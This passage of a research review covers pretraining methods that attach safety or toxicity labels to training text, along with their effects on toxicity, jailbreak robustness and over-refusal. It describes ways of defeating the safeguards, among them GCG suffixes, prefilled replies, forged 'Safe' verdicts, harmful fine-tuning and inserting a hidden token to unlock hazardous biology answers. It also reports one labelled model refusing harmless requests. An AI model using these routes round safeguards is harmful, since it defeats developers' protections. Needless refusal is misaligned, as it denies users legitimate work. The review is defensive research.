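In all these attacks, the "good" token came before the attacker's prompt, and the researchers stopped the model from generating the "bad" one. This setup is realistic for a company that runs the model on its own servers and lets users supply only the prompt. But someone who has downloaded the model can leave out the "good" token or replace it with the "bad" one.

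### Labels that arrive late

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labels need to be present from the start of pretraining. They switched models from ordinary pretraining to conditional training for either the second half of the tokens (about 1.66 billion) or roughly the last tenth (about 300 million), keeping the total number of training tokens the same.

Using labels throughout pretraining gave the best result on all three tasks. The model trained this way produced 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when labels covered only the second half of pretraining and 2.3 when they covered only the last tenth. Labelling throughout also clearly beat the best late method on toxicity. The difference was larger under attack. On personal information, the model with labels throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the level that a late-labelled model reached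 after one.

This is some of the earliest evidence that the timing of labelled harmful text matters, but the comparison changes the amount of labelled text as well as the timing. A model that gets labels only in the last tenth of training sees a tenth as much labelled text, and Korbak and colleagues attribute the result to the quantity of feedback a model receives. When they switched to labelled text, they also reset the learning rate and added two new tokens to the vocabulary, and both control and ability got noticeably worse over the first 100 million tokens. That is a third of the shorter run, so the switch itself may explain part of its poor result.

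The late methods were also weak by current standards. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning, and DPO did not exist yet. Their result shows that labelling throughout pretraining works better than labelling late on a very small model, but not that it works better than modern post-training.

The experiments also did not include any further safety training for the labelled models. Korbak compares alignment methods to the layers of a cake, because each stage of training starts from the probabilities the previous stage produced. On this view, labelled pretraining should make later stages easier. Developers would want this kind of controllability most, but the experiments test only control through the label itself.

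### Numbers, sentences and missing labels

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used labels made of ordinary words and numbers and worked at a much larger scale. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on about 190 or 300 billion tokens, and later some with 8.3 billion parameters. They split the corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each with the Perspective API. About 4% scored 0.5 or more.

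One method, MEDA, writes a number in front of a sample, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for those that score below 0.1. The other, INST, writes a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods labelled 90% of the toxic samples. MEDA labelled 50% of the samples that scored below 0.1, and INST labelled 90% of them. Samples with scores in between got no label, which avoids assigning a class where the classifier is least certain. Overall, 65% of the samples had no label under INST and about 79% under MEDA.

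Prabhumoye and colleagues compared these models with an ordinary one and a filtered one. They replaced the toxic samples in the filtered model's training data with non-toxic ones to keep the amount of text the same. For the models trained on 300 billion tokens, the table gives the share of RealToxicityPrompts openings that had at least one toxic continuation in 25.

| Training data | Label at use time | 357 million | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
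|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Filtered | None | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Numbers (MEDA) | None | 0.31 | 0.34 | – |
| Numbers (MEDA) | Non-toxic | 0.17 | 0.16 | – |
| Sentences (INST) | None | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Sentences (INST) | Non-toxic | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

INST lowered this share by 61% and filtering lowered it by 17%, averaged over the four combinations of the two smaller sizes and two token counts. The 61% figure applies only when the non-toxic sentence comes before the prompt. Without that sentence, INST lowered the share by 5% to 10%, less than filtering did in every case. The separation explanation predicts this pattern.

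Prabhumoye and colleagues report no test in which the ordinary model received the sentence "This is a non-toxic post". Any model may write more politely after that sentence, so labelled training may account for only part of the 61%. That part is probably large, though, because an instruction to be respectful hardly helped Li and colleagues' clean model on the same kind of prompts.

Worded instructions (INST) reduced toxicity by 61%, compared with 54% for numbers (MEDA), but INST also labelled more of the clean text. When Prabhumoye and colleagues gave INST labels to only half of the cleanest samples, as in MEDA, its average reduction was about 56%. When they raised MEDA's share to nine tenths in the smallest setting, it matched INST, with reductions of 60% and 59%. The wording seems to matter little compared with the number of labelled examples.

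Larger models needed fewer labels. With INST labels on only 11% of the cleanest samples, or under 4% of the corpus, toxicity fell by 27% to 37% in the 357-million-parameter models and by 51% to 60% in the 1.3-billion-parameter ones. If this trend continues, a developer of a large model would need to label only a small part of the corpus. Late labelling might also be less of a disadvantage in larger models than it was in Korbak and colleagues' experiments.

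Toxicity fell much less when the researchers labelled text with the classifier's score to two decimal places instead of one of two fixed values. The difference between scores of 0.61 and 0.67 is probably mostly noise, which does not help to predict the text. Having so many distinct labels also leaves few examples of each.

### Does labelling help a model recognise abuse?

If a model learns what toxicity is from labels in its training data, it should detect toxicity better than a model trained without them. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this with four tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive or an intentional insult, and gave the models 32 worked examples in the prompt. On average, INST improved detection by 1.3% over the ordinary model.

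That figure is too small to mean much. The score is the area under the curve, where guessing gives 50, and the ordinary models with up to 1.3 billion parameters scored between 50 and 54, so they could barely do the tasks. Filtering also improved the average score by 2.5%, more than INST did.

The 8.3-billion-parameter models give a slightly better test. The ordinary one scored 54.7, the filtered one 61.0 and the INST one 61.7. Labels and filtering helped by almost the same amount, so the experiment gives little reason to think that labels improve recognition more than filtering does. If the recognition explanation were right, filtering should have hurt, as Longpre and colleagues found when they fine-tuned their models to identify toxic text. Perhaps replacing 4% of the samples left enough toxic text below the threshold for the model to learn from.

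### Source addresses as labels

Google soon used control tokens against toxicity in a commercial model, PaLM 2, according to its 2023 report. Korbak and colleagues mention that this gave good results even though only a fraction of the pretraining data had tokens, which fits what Prabhumoye and colleagues found. But *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, points out that the report has too little detail to reproduce the method. The report omits the score at which text counted as toxic and whether Google scored sentences, documents or something else.

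*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses a text's source as its label, as CTRL did. Its method, MeCo, puts the site's web address in front of each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. The loss excludes the address, because training the model to predict it slightly hurt performance.

MeCo was designed mainly to make training more efficient. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Replacing every web address with a random string gave the same average, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together, whatever the address means.

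Web addresses can also be used to control toxicity. Gao and colleagues repeated Korbak and colleagues' test of 4,096 unprompted texts, but put Wikipedia's address at the start of each. Toxicity was several times lower than without an address. They also gave the address to an ordinary model trained without addresses, a check that Prabhumoye and colleagues left out. Toxicity fell in that model too, but by less, so training with addresses adds to the effect the address already has on an ordinary model.

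Training involves no toxicity classifier because the labels come from each document's source. Detoxify only scores the output, so the model cannot have learned to exploit its errors. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify for both training and evaluation, and Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective for both, which may make their improvements look larger than they are.

The result is weaker evidence about resistance to provocative prompts. CTRL's Wikipedia code also worked well without a prompt but hardly helped when the prompt was toxic. Gao and colleagues did not run the toxicity test with prompts, so it is unclear whether MeCo has the same weakness. They also did not compare MeCo with filtering.

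### Keeping a labelled model usable without its labels

Most users of a released model will not supply a label. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained with web addresses on every document did much worse when tested without them, averaging 50.3% on the ten tests. Two of the tests accounted for about three quarters of the drop. Removing the addresses for the last tenth of training reversed the drop, bringing the average to 56.7%. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training worked almost as well, at 56.4%.

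Wikipedia's address still lowered toxicity after the label-free phase, so labels used early in training can still steer the model after 16 billion tokens of ordinary text. But Gao and colleagues did not study post-training, which changes a model's behaviour much more deliberately than ordinary text does.

Korbak and colleagues dealt with the same problem by leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the match with GPT-3 and barely reduced control. Most samples in the corpus of Prabhumoye and colleagues had no label, and their models did about as well as ordinary models on standard tests when the prompt had no label.

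Inserting strings into text can also affect fluency, though the measured effects are small. INST raised perplexity by 0.85% in the one setting that Prabhumoye and colleagues report, and adding the non-toxic sentence did not harm the models' descriptions of restaurants in a standard writing test. Conditional training made the output of Korbak and colleagues' models somewhat less varied. The harm was clearer for code, where a token came before every line. Their conditionally trained model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one, and filtering did as well or better.

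### When the classifier is wrong

The accuracy of a toxicity label depends on the classifier's score, which can change with how much text the classifier sees. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored ten documents whole and again in pieces. One document scored 0.09 as a whole, but its pieces averaged 0.24. They therefore scored the same 2,000-token samples that the model would train on. However, Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective uses only the first 501 characters. If so, even these labels reflect little more than the opening of each sample.

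Classifiers sometimes wrongly flag text in minority dialects or about minority groups, and labelling does not solve this problem. The model still learns from the flagged text, which gives labelling an advantage over filtering for tasks such as classification. But because that text is labelled "toxic", a model asked for clean text will tend to avoid the dialect or subject, just as a filtered model would. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's bias could affect their methods. Korbak and colleagues chose a version of Detoxify whose training data is meant to reduce this bias. Neither team measured whether the "clean" label made their models worse at writing in minority dialects or about minority groups.

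## Experiments that attach safety judgements or control signals to text

Korbak and colleagues put "good" and "bad" tokens before the text they describe, so the tokens give control only if someone supplies the right one when using the model. Four later designs differ in where they place the label, whether the model learns to produce it, and what happens to it when the model is used.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues scatter a warning tag through harmful text. Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserts a written verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each short passage. Token Inoculation, from Lee, Han and Yun's *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), puts a special token before hazardous sentences and withholds it when the model is used. The MANCELLE models of Castillo and colleagues receive their labels through a separate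 channel, so the labels never appear in the text.

| Design | Where the label stands | Does the model learn to predict it? | At use time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pretraining | At random points inside harmful text | Yes, as ordinary text | SafeBeam reads the tag's probability |
| Safety Reflection Pretraining | After each passage of up to 100 words | Yes, as ordinary text | The model writes verdicts as it answers |
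| Token Inoculation | Before each hazardous sentence | No | The developer leaves the token out |
| MANCELLE | In a separate channel, one set per passage | Yes, through a separate output | The model supplies its own labels unless the developer overrides them |

MANCELLE's labels serve as both detectors and control signals. A label can work as a detector if the model learns to predict it, because the label's probability should rise when the text looks harmful. A label that the model only receives as input can still be used to control the model's output.

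### A warning tag inside harmful text

Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Two classifiers scored each document for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also produces more false alarms. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining why the subject is sensitive. In one example, a web page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education data.

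They also inserted the warning tag at random positions in text judged unsafe, about one tag for every 20 tokens, and never in safe text. They tried rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

The tag's probability depends on the insertion rate as well as on how likely the text is to be unsafe. A well-trained model should give the tag a probability of about 5% at each step if the text is certain to be unsafe, and about 1% if the text has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A program that waited for the tag to appear could therefore let through about 20 harmful tokens. SafeBeam avoids the wait by checking the tag's probability for every candidate continuation.

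This cut is relative, so SafeBeam drops half of the candidates and keeps the rest, even when all of them are harmless or all of them are harmful. It should therefore work best when at least one candidate leads to a safe response, such as a refusal.

Random placement also has a drawback. Li, Tang and colleagues point out that a tag can land before the passage it is meant to mark, so the model does not learn to use it as a judgement on the preceding text. In training, more unsafe text usually follows a tag. A model that emits a tag and keeps generating has in effect labelled its own text "bad", which should make further harmful text more likely.

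### What the tag adds to rewriting

Immediately after pretraining, attacks succeeded 44% of the time on an ordinary model and 11% of the time on the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning that included refusals, all the models had rates near zero. The differences returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on school mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning for a series of models, each trained with one more kind of data than the last.

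| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on safe text made the finished model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns, which fits the recognition explanation. The gap was only five percentage points, so a second pair of training runs might change it, but the result is no evidence that general filtering protects a model from benign fine-tuning.

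The later steps are harder to interpret as evidence about exposure to harm because rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons all teach the model how to respond. The refusal dialogues also resemble post-training data moved to an earlier stage. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% shows that this teaching helps when it comes early, but not that the original harmful text would have helped. None of the steps reduced ability much, and the average over nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. However, the models are weak, with MMLU scores of 27% to 29%, barely above guessing.

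Adding the tag to the rest of the recipe brought the attack success rate down to 8.4%, so the tag seems to cut the remaining rate by more than half. But Maini and colleagues do not make clear whether the 8.4% figure comes from ordinary sampling or from SafeBeam. If it comes from SafeBeam, part of the reduction is due to the decoding method. Li, Tang and colleagues describe the tag as much less effective without SafeBeam.

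Maini and colleagues also tested whether a developer could add the tag later. After the mathematics problems, the rate was about 8% for a model trained with the tag in pretraining and about 30% for a model trained with it only in instruction tuning. They describe the second model's pretraining only as standard, so it probably also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. Those lowered the rate to 20.0% without the tag, so the advantage of adding the tag early may be closer to 12 percentage points than to 22.

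Two other studies support the idea that tags have an effect of their own. Sam and colleagues varied when the same interventions begin, and found that linear probes separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly when the data included tags. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on rewritten text with tags kept more of its refusals under tampering than one trained on rewritten text alone. However, they used only 50 harmful prompts, and their paper shares an author with that of Maini and colleagues.

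The recipe may also make a model refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no such problem on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues tested the released model on 300 everyday requests and counted 88.7% of its replies as helpful, compared with 93.7% for their own ordinary model. The released model refused to write a Japan travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare or an advertisement for nappies.

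### Verdicts that the model writes itself

Li, Tang and colleagues labelled safe text as well as harmful text. They divided each training document into passages of up to 100 words, used a small classifier to label each passage, and inserted the label directly after it. An "Unsafe" label also names a category, such as violence, and is followed by an end-of-text marker, so the model learns to stop once it has labelled something unsafe. The example replies in post-training contain the same kind of labels, beginning with one for the user's request.

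The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. If 100 words make about 130 tokens, pretraining included more than 700 million verdicts. Most of the text is harmless, so the model is mainly trained to check text and find nothing wrong.

To see what pretraining contributes, they compared this model with one trained on verdicts only in post-training. On a set of safe and unsafe replies, the model trained on verdicts in both stages flagged 91.2% of the unsafe ones, and the other model flagged 80.4%. Part of the gain comes from flagging more readily, because the share of flagged replies that were unsafe fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. The F1 score still rose from 88.2% to 93.0%.

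Li, Tang and colleagues then attacked the models with GCG, the automated string search, on two sets of harmful requests, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. They also used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant reply and the model continues from there. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

| Stages with verdicts | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefilling |
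|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Post-training provides most of the protection. Adding safety judgements to the pretraining data then removes 40% to 80% of the harmful behaviour that remains. The judgements alone do not protect the finished model, and on one set of requests the model trained with only the judgements did much worse than the model trained without them.

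The verdicts did reduce harmful output before post-training. When the base models were given the opening of a harmful text to complete, the attack success rate was 2.9% with verdicts and 9.9% without. Ordinary post-training, whose examples contain no verdicts, seems to have taught the model to answer without them. A developer who labels pretraining data this way therefore needs to include the labels in post-training too, or their benefit will be lost.

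Frequent verdicts protected models against attacks better than sparse ones. In models with 360 million parameters, prefilling attacks succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 33% with one every 1,000. GCG attacks on AdvBench succeeded 0.7% and 24% of the time, respectively. Frequent verdicts also give the model more chances to stop during a reply, so the lower success rates don't show that it learned more from them in pretraining.

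Labelled pretraining kept its advantage over post-training alone at four model sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But classification by the models with verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size. Larger models may learn to recognise harm from fewer examples, in which case labelled pretraining would help them less. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that labelling only a later part of the corpus might then be enough.

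The method lowered the average score on six general tests only slightly, from 47.6% for the ordinary model to 46.8%. The model of Maini and colleagues did considerably worse under these attacks than the one with verdicts, but it had a different pretraining corpus, six times as many tokens and different post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the verdicts.

### Harmful answers from harmless data

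Li, Tang and colleagues also ask whether a perfectly safe corpus would be enough. They could not test this with real web text, because nobody can list everything a model was trained on or define harmful content in a way everyone accepts. So they built an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld, with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 outcomes, some of them dangerous.

The training texts connect drugs and outcomes in two directions. Text that starts from a drug and says it leads to heart failure is a useful warning about a side effect, while text that starts from heart failure and names a drug that causes it counts as harmful, because it would answer a question from someone who wants to hurt another person. The researchers trained models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then attacked them by prefilling and by fine-tuning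 on harmless data.

| Treatment of the pretraining data | Prefilling | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful statements as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove all text about dangerous outcomes | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Remove harmful statements and add verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model's training data contained no harmful statements, but the model could often produce them. It had learned the side effects from warnings and learned from harmless examples how to name a drug that causes a given outcome. Rewriting probably did worse than deletion because a warning that names the drug still links it to the side effect.

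The prefilling figures are the higher of two results. One version of the attack begins the reply with an ordinary word, and the other begins it with a forged "Safe" verdict. In this small setting, including verdicts in pretraining made the forged verdict much less effective. It worked 7.6% of the time on the model trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, and 44.2% of the time on a model trained on them only in post-training. The ordinary word worked 3.6% and 25.6% of the time, respectively.

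Removing all text about dangerous outcomes stopped the attacks but lowered general accuracy from 73.46% to 53.89%, while the model with verdicts scored 75.00%. Much of the drop follows from how Li, Tang and colleagues measured ability, though they treat it as a severe loss of capability. One of the three kinds of question in the general test asks about dangerous side effects, which this filter removed from the training text. If the three kinds count equally and are equally hard, failing every question of that kind would lower the score by about 24 points, more than the actual drop of about 20. So the filter may have done little damage to the model's other abilities, but a medical assistant would still need to know about dangerous side effects.

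These results seem compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. O'Brien and colleagues deleted expert virology as a whole, which is closer to removing all text about dangerous outcomes than to removing only the harmful statements, and removing all such text also worked in MedSafetyWorld. Filtering is harder when a developer wants to keep the subject and delete only its misuse. MedSafetyWorld is an extreme case of this problem, because a single step leads from a harmless fact to a harmful answer. A working protocol for a pathogen takes many steps, so it would be much harder for a model to assemble one from harmless parts.

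### Training the forbidden answer behind a token

Token Inoculation extends a fine-tuning technique called inoculation prompting. If useful training examples share an unwanted trait, such as a rude tone, the developer adds an instruction to be rude to every training prompt. Because the instruction accounts for the rudeness, training puts less pressure on the model to become rude in general, so the model should stay more polite when the instruction is absent. The separation explanation applies here to a behaviour instead of a type of document.

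Lee and colleagues review the evidence for this technique. One study they cite found that instructions which bring out the behaviour more strongly also inoculate better. Another used the technique to stop models that had learned to cheat on tasks from misbehaving more widely. In a critique they also cite, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke found that irrelevant phrases reproduce a substantial share of the effect. The model may therefore tie what it learns to any fixed pattern in the training prompts. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next usually weakened the protection, which supports this reading.

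Token Inoculation can reasonably start from a meaningless pattern, because the model can learn what the token stands for. Lee and colleagues took models that had finished training and continued pretraining them on 5,000 biology documents mixed with ordinary encyclopedia text. They scored each biology sentence by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation, such as gene editing, or to clinical medicine. They put the special token before the 40.5% of sentences closest to the laboratory end. They excluded the token from the loss, so the model read it but never learned to produce it.

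Fine-tuning then gave the token its effect. The model trained on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token placed just before the answer. It also trained on 500 of the same questions without the token, paired with refusals, and on about 7,000 harmless examples. When the model is in use, the developer omits the token, and the model should refuse hazardous questions.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The hazardous score is accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of WMDP-Bio, and the general score covers biology, virology and subjects outside the sciences. Plain refusal training used the same data without the hazardous answers. RMU, mentioned earlier, tries to erase knowledge from a trained model.

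| Method | Hazardous score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |

A score of 17.9 is below the 25 that guessing would give, because refusals count as wrong answers. Plain refusal training made the model refuse more of the hazardous questions, but it also made it refuse harmless ones. Its results varied widely between three runs, so its average is a rough guide. On Phi-4, another model with 14 billion parameters, plain refusal training came close to Token Inoculation on the measure that combines safety with usefulness. Token Inoculation worked less well on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it lowered the general score from 63.9 to 49.8, while RMU lowered it to 56.0.

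Marking the text in continued pretraining lowered the model's score on hazardous questions. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 17.9 with the full method and 36.9 when Lee and colleagues used the token only in fine-tuning, while its accuracy in virology was almost the same. Marking 86% of the biology sentences reduced the model's accuracy on harmless virology, and marking only 25% led it to answer more of the hazardous questions.

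Multiple-choice scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so Lee and colleagues also had the models answer in their own words. Token Inoculation led to refusals on 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 94.7% and 48.2% for plain refusal training. RMU produced almost no refusals, and most of its answers were wrong. But 13.8% of its replies to hazardous questions contained details that at least one of three judging models rated as usable for harm, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for plain refusal training.

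### Does more knowledge make refusal more precise?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answer it must withhold. This is close to the recognition explanation, and they tested it with a randomised experiment. They varied the share of hazardous training questions that came with a correct answer, from 30% to 100% in five levels, and trained five models at each level. Everything else in the fine-tuning data stayed the same. They measured how selective each model's refusals were with

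$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}.$$

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. On the free-form answers above, Token Inoculation scores about 0.66 and plain refusal training about 0.49.

Models that could still answer more of the hazardous questions when given the token were more selective in their refusals without it. The rank correlation was 0.54 across 24 runs, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In a smaller version with longer written answers, the correlation was 0.68 across 15 runs.

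The experiment is stronger than a simple comparison of models, but its main correlation relates selectivity to each model's final accuracy, not to the share of correct answers that Lee and colleagues randomly assigned. Something else about a run could affect both selectivity and accuracy. For the version with longer answers, they also report the correlation with the assigned share, which is a little weaker at 0.52. They excluded one of the 25 multiple-choice runs because its refusal rates fell outside limits they had set, and refusal rates are part of the outcome.

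Training on many false answers also gives a model a confusing signal about what the token means, which could make its refusals less selective even if it forgot nothing. The result supports the claim that accurate hazardous examples help a model refuse selectively, but it is less clear whether the knowledge itself is the cause.

Either way, the result fits Rathi and Radford's finding that small models trained with token filtering were worse than an unfiltered one at telling one branch of medicine from another.

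### A control channel outside the text

All three designs so far put their labels in the same stream as the text, where an attacker might imitate or suppress them. Castillo and colleagues built MANCELLE to keep the two separate. Its encoder receives only the labels, while its decoder receives the text and uses the encoder's output at every layer. The decoder sends nothing back to the encoder, so words in a prompt can't directly change the control signal.

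The labels are also much more detailed than "safe" or "unsafe". Castillo and colleagues took them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They started with 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3 model and discarded the rare, inconsistent and uninterpretable ones. They then grouped features with similar meanings and kept the 844 groups that best covered their corpus. The labels for each passage of about 256 tokens list up to 48 groups that are present and up to 48 that are absent.

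During training, the labels describe the passage the model is about to predict, so using them helps it predict that passage. In normal use, a separate output predicts which units the next passage will contain, and the model uses this prediction as its control signal. To steer the model, the developer blends in the pattern of units for a chosen concept.

MANCELLE-3B has about 3 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of educational web text, repeated almost ten times. Castillo and colleagues asked it to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in one of 100 unrelated concepts, such as connections in electrical circuits. A language model scored how clearly the concept was present on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers then used another language model to search for a suffix to the instruction that would remove the concept without ruining the reply. The table gives the score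 before this attack and the share that remained afterwards.

| Model and method of steering | Concept score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, control channel | 1.31 | 92% |
| Pythia-2.8B, instruction, after training on steered replies | 1.61 | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, list of units in the prompt, after training on steered replies | 1.13 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction | 1.19 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction | 1.21 | 19% |

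The closest comparison is Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size and amount of pretraining. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations they used for MANCELLE, with the concept written into the prompt. Although Pythia was pretrained without labels, this prompting steered it more strongly than the control channel steered MANCELLE, and was almost as robust to the suffix search. As with the safety verdicts, much of the control comes from training for it directly in post-training.

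The control channel had a clearer advantage under stronger attacks. A model trained by reinforcement learning to write suffixes removed 2 of 37 steered concepts from MANCELLE and 21 of 47 from Pythia with steering instructions. When an attacker could optimise artificial input tokens directly, MANCELLE kept 81% of its score, while the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept between 33% and 42%.

Castillo and colleagues also ran a more closely matched comparison with smaller models, training a MANCELLE with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same data with the same recipe. After attacks through the prompt, MANCELLE's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored 0.83 or lower with its best steering method. This rules out data and size as explanations for the gap. But the ordinary model had no labels in pretraining, so the experiment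 does not distinguish the effect of the labels from that of the separate channel. Training a third model with the same labels written into its text would have shown how much the channel adds.

The scores are somewhat noisy. Human raters gave the same concept score as the judging model in 60% of cases, though two human raters agreed with each other in only 54%. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass without repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining. MANCELLE-3B scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned Pythia on general tests, with 35.0% on MMLU compared with 38.6%, which they attribute to the repeated data.

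MANCELLE does not test the effect of harmful data. The researchers trained on educational text, did not vary how much toxic or hazardous text it contained, and measured whether a concept appears in a reply, not whether the model refuses a dangerous request. The results show that labels in pretraining can make a model robustly steerable towards everyday subjects. It would take a separate experiment to test whether the same method could steer a model away from abuse or from hazardous knowledge it has learned.

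### When an attacker can reach the label

Control that depends on a label lasts only as long as the developer controls how the model uses the label. The clearest evidence comes from Li, Tang and colleagues, who first assumed that customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service. The developer could then add 30 examples with verdicts to the customer's data and start every reply with the marker that opens a verdict. Under these conditions, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful answers. After the harmful fine-tuning, the rate was above 75% for both the ordinary model and the model of Maini and colleagues. SafeBeam lowered the latter model's rate, but it stayed above 60%.

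Someone who downloads the model can leave out both precautions. Without them, the rates for the model with verdicts rose to 20.75% after training on mathematics and 79.5% after training on harmful answers. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of verdicts gave almost no protection against a deliberate attack on the model's parameters.

MANCELLE's channel has similar limits. When Castillo and colleagues let the attacker write directly into the model's internal layers, most of the steering disappeared. The separation is also less complete when nobody is steering, because the model then predicts its control signal from the text. They acknowledge that a cleverly written prompt might shift that prediction, but they expect such an attack to require access to the model's internals.

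Token Inoculation relies on secrecy even more directly, and Lee and colleagues restrict their claims to models that stay on the developer's servers. Users there can't easily misuse the token, because in fine-tuning it always came at the start of the answer. Typing it into a question raised the refusal rate slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But anyone who has the parameters can put the token at the start of the answer. When the researchers did this, the model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than the original model did.

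## Experiments on when labelled harmful text enters pretraining

Developers who keep and label harmful text must also decide when in pretraining to introduce it. Labels introduced late may have a shallow effect that later fine-tuning easily removes, while labels introduced very early may interfere with the model's learning of basic language. Sam and colleagues described both arguments and ran the most direct test of them. Korbak and colleagues had already found that toxicity labels worked better when used throughout pretraining than when added near its end, but their late-labelled models were also trained on far fewer labels.

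### Four start times

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. From the start (0%), or after 20% or 60% of the tokens, they added the safety material that Maini and colleagues had made from harmful web pages: rewritten versions, refusals, moral lessons and text with warning tags. Before that point, the models trained only on text judged safe. Adding the material from the start repeats Maini and colleagues' recipe.

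A fourth model, labelled 100%, trained on safe text for the entire run. It never received the safety material, so it is a model trained on filtered data. The researchers also ran the schedules with rewriting and refusals but without tags.

The start time determines both when the model first reads about harmful subjects and when it first sees examples of a good response. Sam and colleagues did not vary when raw, unlabelled harmful text appeared in training, so developers cannot learn from their experiment whether such text does less damage early or late.

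### The best start depends on how the model picks its words

Sam and colleagues plot their attack success rates without listing the values, so the table gives the start times that did best on each test. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the ten most probable. SafeBeam uses the probability of the warning tag to discard risky continuations.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
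|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the safe-only base model was the least safe of the four. The recognition explanation predicts this, and Maini and colleagues also found that filtering alone did not help. But the safe-only model was also the only one pretrained without refusals, which could be enough to explain the result.

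Timing had its clearest effect after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. With ordinary sampling, starting about 20% of the way through pretraining then gave the safest model, and starting at 0% also did well. The paper's abstract recommends starting between 20% and 60%, but the 60% start lost its advantage on this test. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model therefore has some reason to start by 20%.

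SafeBeam worked best when the tags were there from the beginning, probably because the 0% model had the most practice at predicting them.

In the paper's detailed results, the 20% and 60% models resisted GCG much better only when they used SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference, although the introduction presents the GCG result as a general benefit of a delayed start. The safe-only model is a poor comparison for SafeBeam because it never saw the tag. The 0% model is a fairer comparison, and its weaker resistance to GCG with SafeBeam is surprising because it did best with SafeBeam when there was no attack.

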